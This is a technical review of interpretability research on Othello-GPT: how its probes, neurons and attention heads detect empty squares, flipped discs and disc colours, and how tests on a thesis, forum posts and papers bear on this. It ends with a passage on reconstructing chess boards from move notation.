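A lookup also doesn't detect repeats. If a player makes an illegal move onto an occupied square, that square's name appears twice in the list, but the square is "not empty" either way. This may explain a result from Cao and colleagues, who trained a linear probe on layer 5 to sort moves into legal ones and three kinds of illegal ones: on an occupied square, on an empty square without outflanking anything, and out of turn. The probe did worst on the first kind, which seems the easiest to spot. Its F1 score there (a measure that counts both misses and false alarms, with 1 as perfect) was 0.64, against an average of 0.77. The probe read the column of the illegal move itself, where the square would count as occupied even if the move had been legal.

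The largest gap is disc colour. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) tested how well a classifier could predict the board from a record of placements alone. The classifier was given the move number and, for each square, whether anyone had played there, which player it was and how many moves ago. This is more information than occupancy, and it describes the board as it would look if no disc ever flipped. The classifier got 81% of squares right in the mine/yours coding, but nearly half of the squares in the sample were empty and therefore easy. On the occupied squares it got only 65%, where always guessing the same owner would get about half. A linear probe on Othello-GPT's activations got 99% of all squares right, and the difference has to come from working out flips.

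## The "flipped" feature and the discs that change colour

Every Othello move adds one disc and changes the colour of at least one disc already on the board. The played feature represents the new disc. Nanda and colleagues found that Othello-GPT also has a direction for each square, called the flipped feature, that represents whether the latest move flipped the disc there.

### What the feature records

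The flipped discs are the difference between two successive boards, leaving aside the new disc:

F(t) = the squares that hold a disc in both s(t−1) and s(t), in different colours

In the four-move example game, F(1), F(2) and F(3) each contain only D5, and F(4) contains C5 and D4. In the mine/yours coding, a disc belongs to F(t) exactly when it is "yours" on both boards.

The current board and the latest move together aren't enough to determine F(t). Suppose the move was A4, and B4, C4 and D4 are all "yours" afterwards. The move may have flipped B4 alone, or B4 and C4, or none of the three, if they already belonged to the player who moved and the flips happened in another direction. Telling these cases apart requires information about the board before the move.

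The flipped feature is surprising partly because legal moves in Othello depend only on the current board and whose turn it is, so a model that predicts them has no direct need to remember which discs the last move flipped. The obvious use for such a record would be to add up the changes move by move, but the model has too few layers to do that. Nanda and colleagues therefore called the encoding "unexpected".

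They trained linear probes to sort squares into flipped and not flipped, in the same way as their probes for the board. Most moves flip only a few discs, so a probe that always answered "not flipped" would have high accuracy. They reported F1 scores instead, here out of 100:

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 for "flipped" | 74.8 | 85.8 | 91.6 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 97.1 | 96.8 | 96.3 |

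The layer 0 score must have been measured at the end of that layer, not on the starting vector, because the board probe was already 90.9% accurate at the same point.

A probe that found every flipped disc but also marked two unflipped discs for every three flipped ones would get an F1 score of 75. Nanda and colleagues didn't report how many of the errors were false alarms, or how well a simple rule based on occupied squares would have done. The scores do show that the model works out flips much more gradually than empty squares, which it has nearly finished identifying after one round of attention.

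Garg also compared the activations with the record of placements using black/white labels, and found that the activations added nothing to what a linear probe could get from the placements. A linear probe can therefore read the effect of flips only when it uses the model's own coding.

### Undoing a flip

To test whether the model uses the flipped feature, Nanda and colleagues picked a disc that the latest move had flipped and subtracted the flipped direction for its square from the residual stream. If the model uses the feature, it should choose moves as though that disc had kept its old colour.

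In the example game, it is Black's turn after White's C4. Undoing the flip of D4 makes that disc black again. C3 and D3 are then no longer legal, because each depended on outflanking a white disc on D4, and F4 becomes legal, because E4 now lies between F4 and a black disc. The model's input still contains the same four moves, so any change in its predictions would have to come from the edit.

The edited model made an average of 0.486 errors per board, against 1.686 without the edit, a reduction of about 71%. Editing a disc's owner by pushing its square directly towards "mine" or "yours" reduced errors by about 96%, from 2.723 to 0.10.

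The flipped direction clearly affects the model's choice of moves, but the result doesn't establish how. Every flipped disc is "yours", so a probe trained to detect flips may point partly along the "yours" direction. Subtracting it would then partly act as an ordinary colour edit. Nanda and colleagues didn't report an edit with this overlap removed, but a later student project on Othello-GPT, described below, removed it before using the flipped direction. The test also measures only the next move, so it can't show whether later columns use the record of flips to work out their own boards.

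### Finding flips from the occupied squares

A column can narrow down which discs flipped before any column has computed the full board. The rule described earlier, which takes all but the farthest disc in each run, gives every disc that could have flipped. At least one of these discs did flip, because every move in the training data is legal.

In the first three moves of the example game, these facts are enough:

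| Move | Runs that start next to the new disc | Discs that could flip | What must have happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Black C5 | D5–E5, D4 | D5 | D5 flipped |
| 2. White C6 | D5–E4, C5 | D5 | D5 flipped |
| 3. Black D6 | D5–D4, C5, C6, E5 | D5 | D5 flipped |
| 4. White C4 | C5–C6, D4–E4, D5 | C5, D4 | C5, D4 or both flipped |

Columns 1, 2 and 3 can therefore all find their flips at the same depth, without knowing a single colour.

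The method stops working at move 4, because White's C4 has a run of two discs to its right and another below it, and either run could have made the move legal. Filling in the column requires the colours of C5, C6, D4 and E4, which show that both C5 and D4 flipped.

The number of possibilities has a simple formula. A run of n discs allows n outcomes, from no flips to n − 1, and legality rules out the case with no flips anywhere. If the runs have lengths n₁, n₂, ..., n_k, the number of possible sets of flips is

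n₁ × n₂ × ... × n_k − 1

This gives one possible set of flips for each of the first three moves and 2 × 2 × 1 − 1 = 3 for move 4. If Black then plays B4, the run of three discs below it and the run of two on the diagonal allow five possible sets. If C3 is the last empty square, there are 3,999. Knowing which squares are occupied can therefore settle some flips at the start of a game, but later it can only narrow them down.

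Othello-GPT gets worse as games go on. Cao and colleagues found that the total probability it gives to illegal moves rose during the game to 7.1% at move 58. Harder flips are one possible cause, and another is that the number of legal moves changes as the board fills.

The colours needed for move 4 are easy to get because none of the four discs involved has flipped before. Black placed C5, White placed C6, and D4 and E4 are starting discs. A column can find both flips from the discs' original owners. More generally, a first guess at the flips based on original owners will be right wherever the relevant discs haven't flipped before.

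He, Ge and colleagues (2024) traced such a case in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained their own Othello model, with 6 layers and 1.2 million parameters, and interpreted it with sparse dictionary learning. This method learns many directions and describes each activation vector as a sum of a few of them, in the hope that each direction, or "feature", has one meaning.

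In the game that He and colleagues examined, White played D2 at move 6, Black played C3 at move 7, and White played B4 at move 8, which flipped C3. The second layer's MLP wrote a feature that marked C3 as belonging to White. The three features that contributed most to it came from the first layer's attention heads and represented the three moves on the diagonal. The heads also supplied the owner of each disc, so the MLP could act as an AND gate, marking C3 as flipped when the three discs were white, black and white in that order. Two layers were enough because every disc on the line still had its original colour when White played B4. He and colleagues claim this only for the input they traced.

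Researchers also found features in the first layer's MLP that stood for a move to a particular square together with a flip in a particular direction, such as a flip of the disc to its right. By that point, each column has collected information from earlier columns only once, when those columns held only their own moves. These features must therefore depend on which squares were occupied and who filled them, not on a board that an earlier column had already computed.

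The researcher who studied the 6-by-6 model in 2025 had conjectured that the model starts with an estimate that covers all the discs a move might capture, then refines it in later layers as it computes more of the board. The rising F1 scores fit this conjecture, but the researcher didn't trace the refinement.

### A neuron that marks a whole column

*How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* traces an early estimate of disc colours to single neurons in the 8-by-8 model. It starts with one square, C4, at the sixth move of one game. The probe's reading for C4 was split about evenly between "mine" and "yours" after layer 0, and was correctly "yours" after layer 1. Nearly all of the change came from layer 1's MLP, where neuron 421 (L1N421) was among the largest contributors.

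The neuron's output weights push B4, C4 and D4 away from "mine". Its input is high when the latest move is A4, partly because of that move's starting vector and partly because of the "move detector" neuron for A4 in layer 0. Playing A4 therefore shifts the squares below it towards "yours".

L1N421 supplied about 37% of the shift for C4, and about 60% of its activation came from A4 having been the latest move, so this rule explains 20–25% of the shift. Two other neurons in the same layer, also rarely active, supplied another 30% and pushed several squares below A4 in the same direction.

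The note then reports a check of L1N421 in 50 games. In 13 of them, B4 and C4 were not both "yours" after the move A4. In six of these, one of the two squares was empty and the neuron was inactive. In the other seven, both squares had discs and at least one was "mine", but the neuron was active. L1N421 therefore implements the A4 heuristic mentioned earlier, which checks that B4 and C4 are occupied but not who owns the discs.

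The heuristic is nearly the same as finding flips from runs of occupied squares. D4 and E4 have discs from the start of the game, so only B4 and C4 can be empty between A4 and E4. If both are occupied, there is a run of at least four discs below A4. When F4 is empty, that run ends at E4, and the discs in it that could have flipped are B4, C4 and D4. The neuron marks all three regardless of the colours that determine whether they flipped. In the 50 games, this was right for B4 and C4 in 37 of the 44 cases (84%) where the neuron was active.

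The neuron responds to discs that A4 might have outflanked, whether or not it did. Cao and colleagues' summary of it as part of a circuit for the flanking rule is therefore only loosely true.

### How the neuron checks for an empty square

The check on B4 uses a second neuron, L0N377, in the layer below. It is active when A4 is the latest move and B4 is still empty, and its output suppresses L1N421. Three attention heads in layer 0 (heads 1, 4 and 5) supply the information about whether B4 is empty. Their attention patterns change little from game to game, but if B4 has been played, what they copy from that point in the move sequence strongly suppresses L0N377.

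| Is there a disc on B4 when A4 is played? | Effect of the three heads on L0N377 | L0N377 | L1N421 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | strong push down | inactive | active, if C4 is also occupied |
| No | no such push | active | inactive |

The model presumably has a similar check for C4, but the note didn't trace it.

The chain shows how a column can combine its own move with a fact about earlier moves in two layers. It also shows a limit of He and colleagues' method. Their way of dividing up an MLP's output credits inputs that switch on helpful neurons, but it can miss inputs that switch off unhelpful ones. B4 helps L1N421 by switching off a neuron that would have suppressed it, so a trace that counts only positive contributions could find the link to A4 and miss the link to B4.

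### When the rule is wrong

The seven games where L1N421 was active by mistake show what happens after a wrong push. The note counted a square as "mine" or "yours" when the probe gave that label a probability above 0.8, and as unclear otherwise. All the squares in this table should be "mine":

| Game | Move | Square | Reads "yours" after | Unclear after | Reads "mine" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
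| 4 | 35 | C4 | layer 1 | layer 2 | layer 3 |
| 12 | 50 | C4 | layer 2 | layer 3 | layer 4 |
| 23 | 25 | B4 and C4 | layer 2 | layer 3 | layer 4 |
| 26 | 11 | B4 | layer 0 | layers 1–2 | layer 3 |
| 26 | 11 | C4 | – | layers 0–2 | layer 3 |
| 32 | 54 | C4 | – | layers 0–2 | layer 3 |
| 39 | 57 | C4 | layer 0 | layers 1–2 | layer 3 |
| 47 | 40 | C4 | – | layer 0 | layer 1 |

The model reached the right answer every time, by layer 4 at the latest. Neuron L1N421 can't have caused all of the earlier errors. In games 26 and 39, a square already read "yours" after layer 0, before the neuron had run, and in game 47 the rest of layer 1 immediately outweighed the neuron.

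The later layers have the information to correct the guess, because by then each column also has a provisional board and can check whether the discs below A4 were the opponent's, with one of the player's own discs at the far end. But nobody traced which components make the correction. The 2024 forum post that calls Othello-GPT "a bag of heuristics", with this neuron as its main example, uses the word "correct" cautiously. Some of the rules that cancel each other run in parallel, so one may not be repairing the other's mistake.

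The readings also depend on the probe. The forum post used a probe trained on layer 6 to read all the earlier layers, and it notes that a separate probe for each layer might give somewhat different results. For example, a probe trained on layer 1 might give a clearer reading of a square that looks unclear after that layer.

### Many small rules or something more general

The researchers' best guess in the forum post is that Othello-GPT works out the board with many independent rules like this one, each covering a small part of the board, though they could not rule out a single compact algorithm alongside them. They noted that the rule for A4 does not work elsewhere on the board, and that readings for individual squares often rise and fall through layers 0 to 4, as would happen if many imperfect rules each contributed to the reading.

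Most of the post's evidence, however, concerns neurons that use the board after the model has worked it out. There are 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal, and for 75.2% of them the post reports a neuron in layers 4 to 6 that detects the pattern almost perfectly. Its evidence for how the model works out the board is one rule traced in detail and the rise and fall of the probe readings.

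A 2025 bachelor's thesis tested the idea directly on flips. It started with L1N1411, a neuron in layer 1. The neuron's weights suggested that it was active when a player filled F5, G6 or H7 and outflanked the discs on the diagonal between that square and C2. In the game the thesis examined, this neuron was responsible for marking D3 as flipped.

The student then wrote down every rule of this kind. Each rule specified a disc that closes the line, a direction, and a number of discs to flip, from one to six. A neuron counted as following a rule if its average activation over 10,000 games was at least 0.17 higher when the rule applied than when it didn't. Most rules had few or no matching neurons, but some had a great many, especially in the later layers.

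In the test, the student worked out which rules applied to a given move, then took every neuron in one layer that matched none of those rules and replaced its activation with its average. If the matching neurons do the flipping, the flipped probe should still give the same answers as in the normal model. The comparison used only squares whose reading changed in that layer, from "not flipped" to "flipped" or the reverse.

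Keeping the matching neurons worked no better than replacing every neuron in the layer with its average, except in later layers, where so many neurons matched a rule that the test left much of the layer intact. The student called this "mild evidence" against the idea that individual neurons carry out interpretable rules.

"Mild" seems right, given the doubts the student raised. The test covered one specific set of rules, and the threshold for matching a neuron to a rule could have been stricter. The code might also have contained a bug, since the student had checked it thoroughly on only one example, L1N1411, where it worked. In hindsight, the student would have picked rules at random and checked whether their neurons behaved as expected before running the full experiment.

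Another problem is that the scoring included squares that went from "flipped" to "not flipped", while every rule in the set describes a flip. A neuron that corrects a wrong "flipped" label matches no rule, so the test would remove it and then count the missing correction as a failure. If early layers mark too many discs as flipped and later layers correct them, these corrections are a large part of the computation. The result is therefore good evidence against a simple picture in which each flip has its own neurons and the rest don't matter, but weaker evidence against a mixture of rough rules that overlap and cancel.

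### What decision trees explain

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* looked for rules on a larger scale, without deciding in advance what they should be. Using 6,000 games, it fitted a decision tree to each neuron, which predicts the neuron's activation from a series of up to four yes-or-no questions. The questions could cover the state of any square, the latest move, and which discs that move had flipped.

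In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation (R² > 0.7) for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Neurons that the trees explained this well were concentrated in layers 5 and 6, where the model picks legal moves. The paper describes layers 0 to 4 as building the board in a more distributed way that the trees only partly capture.

Its experiments with replacing neurons support this. The model still predicted legal moves accurately when the trees' outputs replaced the neurons they described well. Removing those neurons or setting them to their averages sharply reduced performance, most of all in layers 5 and 6. The trees therefore capture something the model relies on, mostly after it has worked out the board.

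The trees received the true list of flipped discs as an input, so a tree can describe a neuron as "active when G2 has just flipped" without explaining how the model worked out that G2 had flipped. A neuron that responds only to a flip may be using that information rather than producing it. Of the four neurons whose trees best matched the G2 description, two wrote "G2 is yours" to the residual stream, as a neuron that updates the board should, and the other two did something else connected with G2.

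The poor fit in early layers doesn't prove that those layers have no rules, either. A decision tree limited to four questions can't capture a neuron that needs five conditions at once, and a flip along a long line can easily need that many. Early neurons might also follow the model's provisional board, which differs from the true one wherever the first guesses are wrong. However, trees that used the model's own probe readings instead of the true board performed about as well, which is some evidence against this second explanation.

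Another explanation is that single neurons are the wrong unit to study. Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, argues that neurons often take part in several unrelated computations, which limits how well any rule can describe a single neuron. Zhang trained a 6-layer model on 6-by-6 Othello, replaced each MLP with a sparse version whose features are each meant to have one meaning, and fitted decision trees to those features. The trees could use about 700 yes-or-no facts about the game, including which discs had flipped and in which directions. The sparse versions barely changed the model's accuracy, so they had lost little that matters.

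| Layer (from 0) | Features with a near-perfect rule (F1 > 0.99) | Features with a fair rule (F1 > 0.90) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.1% | 84.9% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 75.7% |
| 2 | 10.4% | 67.5% |
| 3 | 4.9% | 48.7% |
| 4 | 4.1% | 57.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 70.8% |

With sparse features, the first layer becomes the easiest to explain. Its rules mostly check simple facts, such as whether anyone has played on a given square. The share of near-perfect rules falls across the layers that work out the colours. In the last layer, many of the rules with a fair fit come from deep trees that Zhang doesn't consider readable.

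Zhang remarks that most of the unexplained features in layer 4, where the linear probe for the board was most accurate, seemed to compute the directions and positions of flips, but gives no count. This observation is a little odd, because the trees could test for flipped discs and flip directions, so a feature that simply meant "D5 flipped" should have been easy to describe. These features may represent something less clear-cut, such as a flip that is likely but not yet certain, or a correction to an earlier guess.

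In a variant of Othello from Chawla and colleagues, only the two outermost discs of a run flip. Marking the whole run as flipped, as L1N421 does, would therefore give the wrong colours in the middle of any run of three or more discs. On a scale where 0 means guessing evenly among all moves and 1 means matching the legal moves perfectly, a model trained on this variant scored 0.988, against 0.995 for ordinary Othello. The same kind of network can thus learn a different flipping rule almost as well. We would expect this if training assembles whatever local rules fit the data, but a more general method with a different last step would produce the same result.

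The evidence for local rules is therefore strong in the early layers, for occupied squares and first guesses at disc colours, and in the late layers, for legal moves. It is weakest in the middle layers, where most of the colours become correct. Methods that examine one neuron or one MLP feature at a time are poorly suited to finding everything that happens there. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* excludes the attention-dependent mechanisms that pass a disc's owner from one move's column to the next.

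## How attention recovers each disc's colour from earlier moves

An MLP can mark the discs that the latest move flipped, but most discs on the board didn't flip on that move. A column has to get their colours from earlier columns, and only attention can bring them in. In 2023, after looking at a single move in one game, Nanda guessed that MLPs work out the captures and attention collects the results. On that move, the MLP layers added almost nothing to the readings of disc colour, except along a line of discs that the opponent had just captured.

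The most detailed account of how attention collects colours from earlier moves comes from the 2025 bachelor's thesis that also tested the rules for flipping. The student called the mechanism the "previous color circuit", using "circuit" loosely to mean a rough approximation of what the attention layers do.

### Heads that read every second move

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* sorted the attention heads of an 8-layer Othello model by the moves they attend to. Mine-heads attend to moves by the player about to move, which are 1, 3, 5 and so on steps back from the latest move. Yours-heads attend to moves by the player who just moved, which are 0, 2, 4 and so on steps back, including the latest move itself. A few other heads attend only to the newest moves or only to the first one.

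| Layer (from 1) | Mine-heads | Yours-heads | Other heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 25% | 38% |
| 2 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 4 | 87% | 13% | 1% |
| 5 | 62% | 25% | 13% |
| 6 | 50% | 38% | 13% |
| 7 | 10% | 12% | 78% |
| 8 | 0% | 26% | 73% |

The two kinds dominate the layers where the model works out the colours and are rarer in later layers, once it has worked out the board. They also appear in a model with only one layer.

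The names vary between papers. Nanda and colleagues describe some first-layer heads as attending to "my" moves. This report calls them yours-heads because they attend to moves at even distances. The paper by He and colleagues also uses "my" for the player who just moved.

To pick out one player's moves, a head needs only information about whose turn it was at each position. He and colleagues examined a head in their smaller model that attends to the opponent's moves, and split one of its attention scores, from position 14 to position 13, into contributions from pairs of features. The largest came from the position vectors and from early features that recorded which colour had moved. Neither depends on the board, so the head can use the same alternating pattern in every game.

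The student measured the variance of the attention weights across 200 games. It averaged 0.0007, a typical deviation of about 0.026, which is small next to a weight of 0.3 but not next to a weight of 0.05. Weights usually shrink with distance, so the patterns are less fixed for old moves than the average suggests. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, heads in the early layers attend to moves across the whole game, and heads in later layers attend only to the nearest ones.

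A head with a nearly fixed attention pattern can't search for the move that last changed a particular square, as the D5 head in the 6-by-6 model does for the move that filled D5. It also applies one set of weights to all 64 squares, though squares such as C4 and F6 usually last changed at different moves. A recent flip can therefore count for more than an old colour only if the earlier column recorded the flip more strongly.

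### Copying a label with the right sign

An unflipped disc's label alternates between "mine" and "yours" with each move, so a disc labelled "yours" in column 17 is "mine" in column 20, while one labelled "yours" in column 18 is still "yours" in column 20. A mine-head attends only to columns an odd distance back, so it can swap every label it copies, and a yours-head attends only to columns an even distance back, so it can copy every label unchanged.

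| The earlier column holds | A mine-head should write | A yours-head should write |
|---|---|---|
| D3 is yours | D3 is mine | D3 is yours |
| D3 is mine | D3 is yours | D3 is mine |
| D3 has just flipped | D3 is mine | D3 is yours |

The last row follows from the first, since a disc that has just flipped is always "yours" in the column of the move that flipped it. The table also shows why it helps for heads to specialize. Each head applies the same linear map to everything it copies, so a head that attended equally to moves at odd and even distances would mix correct labels with reversed ones.

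The student checked these rules against the model's weights, much as Nanda and colleagues did for the played feature. The student passed a probe direction, such as "D3 is yours", through a head's value and output matrices and compared the result with the direction that separates "yours" from "mine". The results largely matched the rules, and the flipped direction had the largest effect on the colour the heads wrote. In the first four layers, different heads had this effect on different regions of the board. To map the regions, the student first removed the part of the flipped direction that overlapped with "yours", so the effect isn't just due to that overlap.

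A disc that is "mine" can't have flipped on the latest move, so the student expected heads that write "mine" to write "not flipped" as well. The weights did not match this expectation.

Leaving aside the differences between heads, the account amounts to a weighted sum:

colour(q, t) = Σ_j w(t − j) · (−1)^(t − j) · label(q, j) · strength(q, j)

The term label(q, j) is +1 if column j represents the disc on square q as "mine" and −1 if it represents it as "yours". The weight w shrinks with distance, and the factor (−1)^(t − j) reverses labels from columns an odd number of moves away. The strength is greater if move j flipped the disc. A positive total means "mine" and a negative total means "yours". The labels come from each column's provisional board at that depth, so they can be wrong. After attention adds the sum to the column, the MLP applies the latest move.

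### One disc over four moves

The student's example follows the disc on D3 through part of one game. Position numbers start at 0, so Black moved at positions 16 and 18, and White at 17 and 19.

| Point in the computation | D3 according to the model |
|---|---|
| Position 16, after the first layer | flipped to black |
| Position 18 | white, which is wrong |
| Position 19, before the second layer's attention | white ("yours") |
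| Position 19, after the second layer's attention | black ("mine") |
| Position 19, after the second layer's MLP | flipped to white ("yours") |

The attention heads at position 19 changed the reading of D3 from white to black. The student attributed this to the flip at position 16, and splitting the heads' output by source position supported that explanation. The correction is right only because White didn't flip D3 back at position 17, so the flip at 16 doesn't by itself prove that D3 was still black.

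D3 was black just before White's move at position 19. The move flipped the disc, and the MLP in the same layer recorded the flip, mainly through neuron L1N1411. A probe's reading between the attention heads and the MLP is correct for the board before the move, but it would count as an error if scored against the board after the move. Without the correction, the final colour could still have come out right by accident, but the column would probably have had no flip to record for later columns, because White can't flip a white disc.

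*othello gpt 1* (2025), the study of the 6-by-6 model, proposed the same two steps. From the point of view of the player about to move, a disc that was "yours" on the previous board stays "yours". One that was "mine" becomes "yours" if the latest move captured it, as with D3, and otherwise stays "mine". The study's linear probes read the previous board almost as accurately as the current one. As with the empty squares, this doesn't show that a column receives the previous board.

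### Why a flip has to count for more

A small calculation with invented numbers shows the problem that the extra strength solves. Suppose a column gives the five columns before it weights of 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, from newest to oldest, and the heads have already corrected the labels for whose turn it was.

If the newest of the five moves flipped a disc, only that move's column has the new colour. It contributes 0.30, and the four older columns contribute 0.70 for the old colour, so a plain average wrongly gives the old colour. If the newest column counts three times as much, the new colour gets 0.90 and the old colour still gets 0.70.

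| Which move flipped the disc | Plain average, new colour against old | Flip counted three times |
|---|---|---|
| Newest | 0.30 against 0.70 | 0.90 against 0.70 |
| Second newest | 0.55 against 0.45 | 1.05 against 0.45 |
| Third newest | 0.75 against 0.25 | 1.15 against 0.25 |
| Fourth newest | 0.90 against 0.10 | 1.20 against 0.10 |

With these weights, the extra strength changes the outcome only when the newest move flipped the disc or a recent column is wrong, as with D3. D3's newest column had white, the third newest recorded the flip to black, and the two oldest had white because the flip hadn't happened yet. If the second newest column had black, a plain average would give black 0.45 and white 0.55, while counting the flip three times would give black 0.85 and white 0.55. If the second newest column were also wrong, white would win by 0.80 to 0.60, even with the flip counted three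 times.

The sum doesn't always agree with the last-change rule. Suppose the oldest of the five moves flipped a disc to white and the newest flipped it back to black. The disc is now black, but the sum gives both colours 0.90.

### How much of the attention output this explains

To test the account on a larger scale, the student ran the model on 64,000 games with the residual stream reduced to its average plus the directions for "mine", "yours" and "flipped". The student then used the board probes to read disc colours from each attention layer's output, and compared them with the colours read from the same layer in the unmodified model. The comparison excluded empty squares.

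The two readings agreed on 81.8% of discs, or 76.8% with the flipped direction alone. Each disc has two possible owners, so unrelated readings would agree about half the time. Agreement reached 97% for some combinations of layer, position and square. It also differed between the rim of the board and the inner squares. The student didn't remember seeing figures that high for the flipped direction alone, so chose the name "previous color" over "last flipped".

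These percentages measure agreement with the attention layer, whose output can differ from the true board, as it does whenever the MLP still has to flip a disc. The test also combines what a head copies from earlier columns with what a yours-head reads in its own column. The student forgot to include the direction for newly placed discs, which may have lowered the scores. Even so, a gap of 18 percentage points is large, and the student concluded that the model does something more complicated.

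All of this evidence comes from one student's project on one model, written up two to three months after the project ended. Nobody seems to have repeated the 64,000-game test. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* cites the mechanism without testing it, and neither Zhang nor Cao and colleagues, writing in November 2026, examined how attention heads copy colours.

### Six squares from three moves

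The best independent support is older than the thesis. In the game where White's B4 flipped C3 at move 8, He and colleagues also traced the strongest feature in the third attention layer back to its sources. The feature stood for the owners of six squares after that move. Its three largest contributions came from three different columns. In the table, "yours" is the player who just moved. (He and colleagues' diagram numbers the board's columns from 0, so their B4 is B5 in the notation of the four-move example game.)

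| Source column | Squares | Owner | Label in the source column | Label after move 8 | Head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move 6, by White | D2 | White | yours | yours | 5 |
| Move 7, by Black | C2, D3, E4 | Black | yours | mine | 2 |
| Move 8, by White | C3, D4 | White | yours | yours | 5 |

Head 5 copied labels unchanged from White's two moves, and head 2 reversed the label from Black's move. For each source move, one head supplied 105% to 113% of the total contribution, and the other heads together had a small opposite effect. The thesis describes the same split between mine-heads and yours-heads, but this model has about a twentieth of the parameters.

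But the three contributions made up only a small part of the feature's activation. Most of the rest came from other features with the same or nearly the same meaning, which He and colleagues attributed to redundancy.

### A mixture of carrying and rebuilding

In form, the previous color circuit resembles carrying the board forward. At each layer, a column takes in a board from before its move and the MLP applies the move. But what attention takes in is a mixture of unfinished boards from several earlier columns, with extra weight on recorded flips:

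new board at t = f(weighted mixture of provisional boards before t, m(t))

According to the thesis, this mixture reaches back about ten moves. The argument from depth doesn't rule the method out, because no single column has to be finished or even correct. The method is similar to the repeated rounds of rough updates described earlier, except that a column reads several others at once.

The test with the flipped direction alone suggests that attention rebuilds disc colours from records of flips. That version had these records but no boards to copy, yet it agreed with the attention layers on 76.8% of discs. Adding the labels "mine" and "yours" raised agreement by five percentage points. Some of the copying may therefore depend on individual records of flips, as it would in a model that looked up the last change to each square.

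Attention probably shifts with depth from rebuilding the board out of past moves to copying it from earlier columns. In the first layer, each earlier column holds only its own move, so attention can only rebuild. A linear probe on the fourth layer's output classifies about 98% of squares correctly, so a fifth-layer head that attends to a neighbouring column can copy a nearly finished board. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* and the thesis both list one fifth-layer head as attending to the newest positions. If that head reads the previous column and not its own, it is the closest thing in the model to carrying the board forward. The thesis also reports that the last layer's attention output, together with what the column held after the first layer, is enough to predict mostly legal moves.

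A model that can copy a nearly correct board from the previous column has less need to average over ten columns, but averaging still corrects errors, as it did for D3. It also helps with attention dropout, which the developers used when training Othello-GPT. Dropout randomly removes some attention weights during training, so a column that relied on one earlier column would often lose its source. Nanda suggests that dropout encourages this redundancy, but it can't be the whole explanation, because He and colleagues found redundant features in a model they had trained without dropout.

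### A disc untouched for thirty moves

Suppose move 10 flipped a disc and no later move has flipped it again. Column 40 gives column 10 very little attention weight, so copying the colour directly would give only a faint signal. The colour can instead pass through the columns in between. If each layer reaches ten moves back, columns around move 20 can copy the colour from column 10, columns around move 30 can copy it from them, and column 40 can then copy it from the columns around move 30. This takes three layers, whereas copying it one move at a time would take thirty. Early heads that attend across the whole game could reduce the number of layers needed.

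Once the colour has spread, an untouched disc is the easiest to get right, because every recent column records the same owner for it after the correction for whose turn it was. In the invented example, the right colour gets 1.00 and the wrong one gets 0. Discs that changed in the last move or two most need the extra strength of a flip.

Agreement between columns can also preserve a mistake. If the recent columns all have the wrong owner for a disc, the only evidence against them is an old flip with very little weight. Attention also unavoidably fetches outdated boards along with current ones, though later boards or flipped features usually outweigh the outdated ones. He and colleagues speculated that when this doesn't happen, the wrong board could lead to an illegal prediction, but they did not trace such a failure.

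### A forced pass

The alternation between odd and even distances works only if the players take turns. When a player has no legal move, the opponent moves twice in a row. Whether this breaks the pattern depends on how the input represents a pass. Zhang gave passes their own token, so every turn takes up a position and the alternation continues. The column for a pass has no new disc and no flips. It is unclear whether Othello-GPT has such a token, because Li and colleagues and Nanda describe its vocabulary differently.

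If the input doesn't record a pass, the copying rules give wrong labels. Suppose Black has a disc in a corner. White plays move 30, Black has no legal move, and White plays move 31. It is now Black's turn, so the corner disc is "mine".

| Column | Label of the black corner disc there | Distance from column 31 | Label copied to column 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29, after Black's move | yours | 2, unchanged | yours (wrong) |
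| 30, after White's move | mine | 1, reversed | yours (wrong) |

The table is based on the assumption that column 30 labels the board as though Black were about to move, as the usual alternation of turns implies. White's new disc at move 31 is correctly labelled "yours". Column 31 would therefore have correct labels for discs that changed at move 31 and reversed labels for all the others. Later columns would copy these errors too, so each reversed label would stay wrong until another move flipped its disc.

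Black would normally play move 31, so White's move looks out of turn, and the model may be able to detect this. Cao and colleagues trained a probe that can pick out such moves, but it reads layer 5, by which point the colours are mostly settled. Nobody has shown that the model uses this information to reverse its labels.

Games with a forced pass would be a good test of this account. Researchers could compare the model's accuracy on discs that last changed before the pass with its accuracy on discs that changed after it. If the model copies labels by odd and even distance and the input doesn't mark the pass, it should get one group right and the other wrong. The errors would be on the older discs if the labels are based on who is really about to move, and on the newer discs if they are the odd/even labels that Nanda and colleagues used. A model that kept track of whose turn it was in some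 other way would show no such split.

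## Rebuilding a chess board from a list of moves

The hard part of following an Othello game from its move list is working out which discs flip, because the list doesn't record this. Chess has no flips, and a move only takes a piece from one square to another and removes any enemy piece there. No other square changes, except in castling and en passant. What stands on a square therefore depends on the last move to or from it. How easily a model can use this depends on the notation used for the moves.

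### The last move on a square

There are two common ways to write a chess move. Source-target notation names the square a piece left and the square it reached, as in g1f3. Piece-letter notation, the ordinary kind, gives the kind of piece and the square it reached, as in Nf3, where N stands for knight. Pawn moves have no letter. The same opening looks like this in both, counting each player's turn as one move:

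| Move | Player | Source-target | Piece-letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White | e2e4 | e4 |
| 2 | Black | e7e5 | e5 |
| 3 | White | g1f3 | Nf3 |
| 4 | Black | b8c6 | Nc6 |
| 5 | White | f1b5 | Bb5 |
| 6 | Black | a7a6 | a6 |
| 7 | White | b5a4 | Ba4 |
| 8 | Black | g8f6 | Nf6 |
| 9 | White | e1g1 | O-O |

In source-target notation, a model can find out whether a square is occupied by looking up one move. For a square q after move t, write

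λ(q, t) = the largest j ≤ t such that move j starts or ends on q

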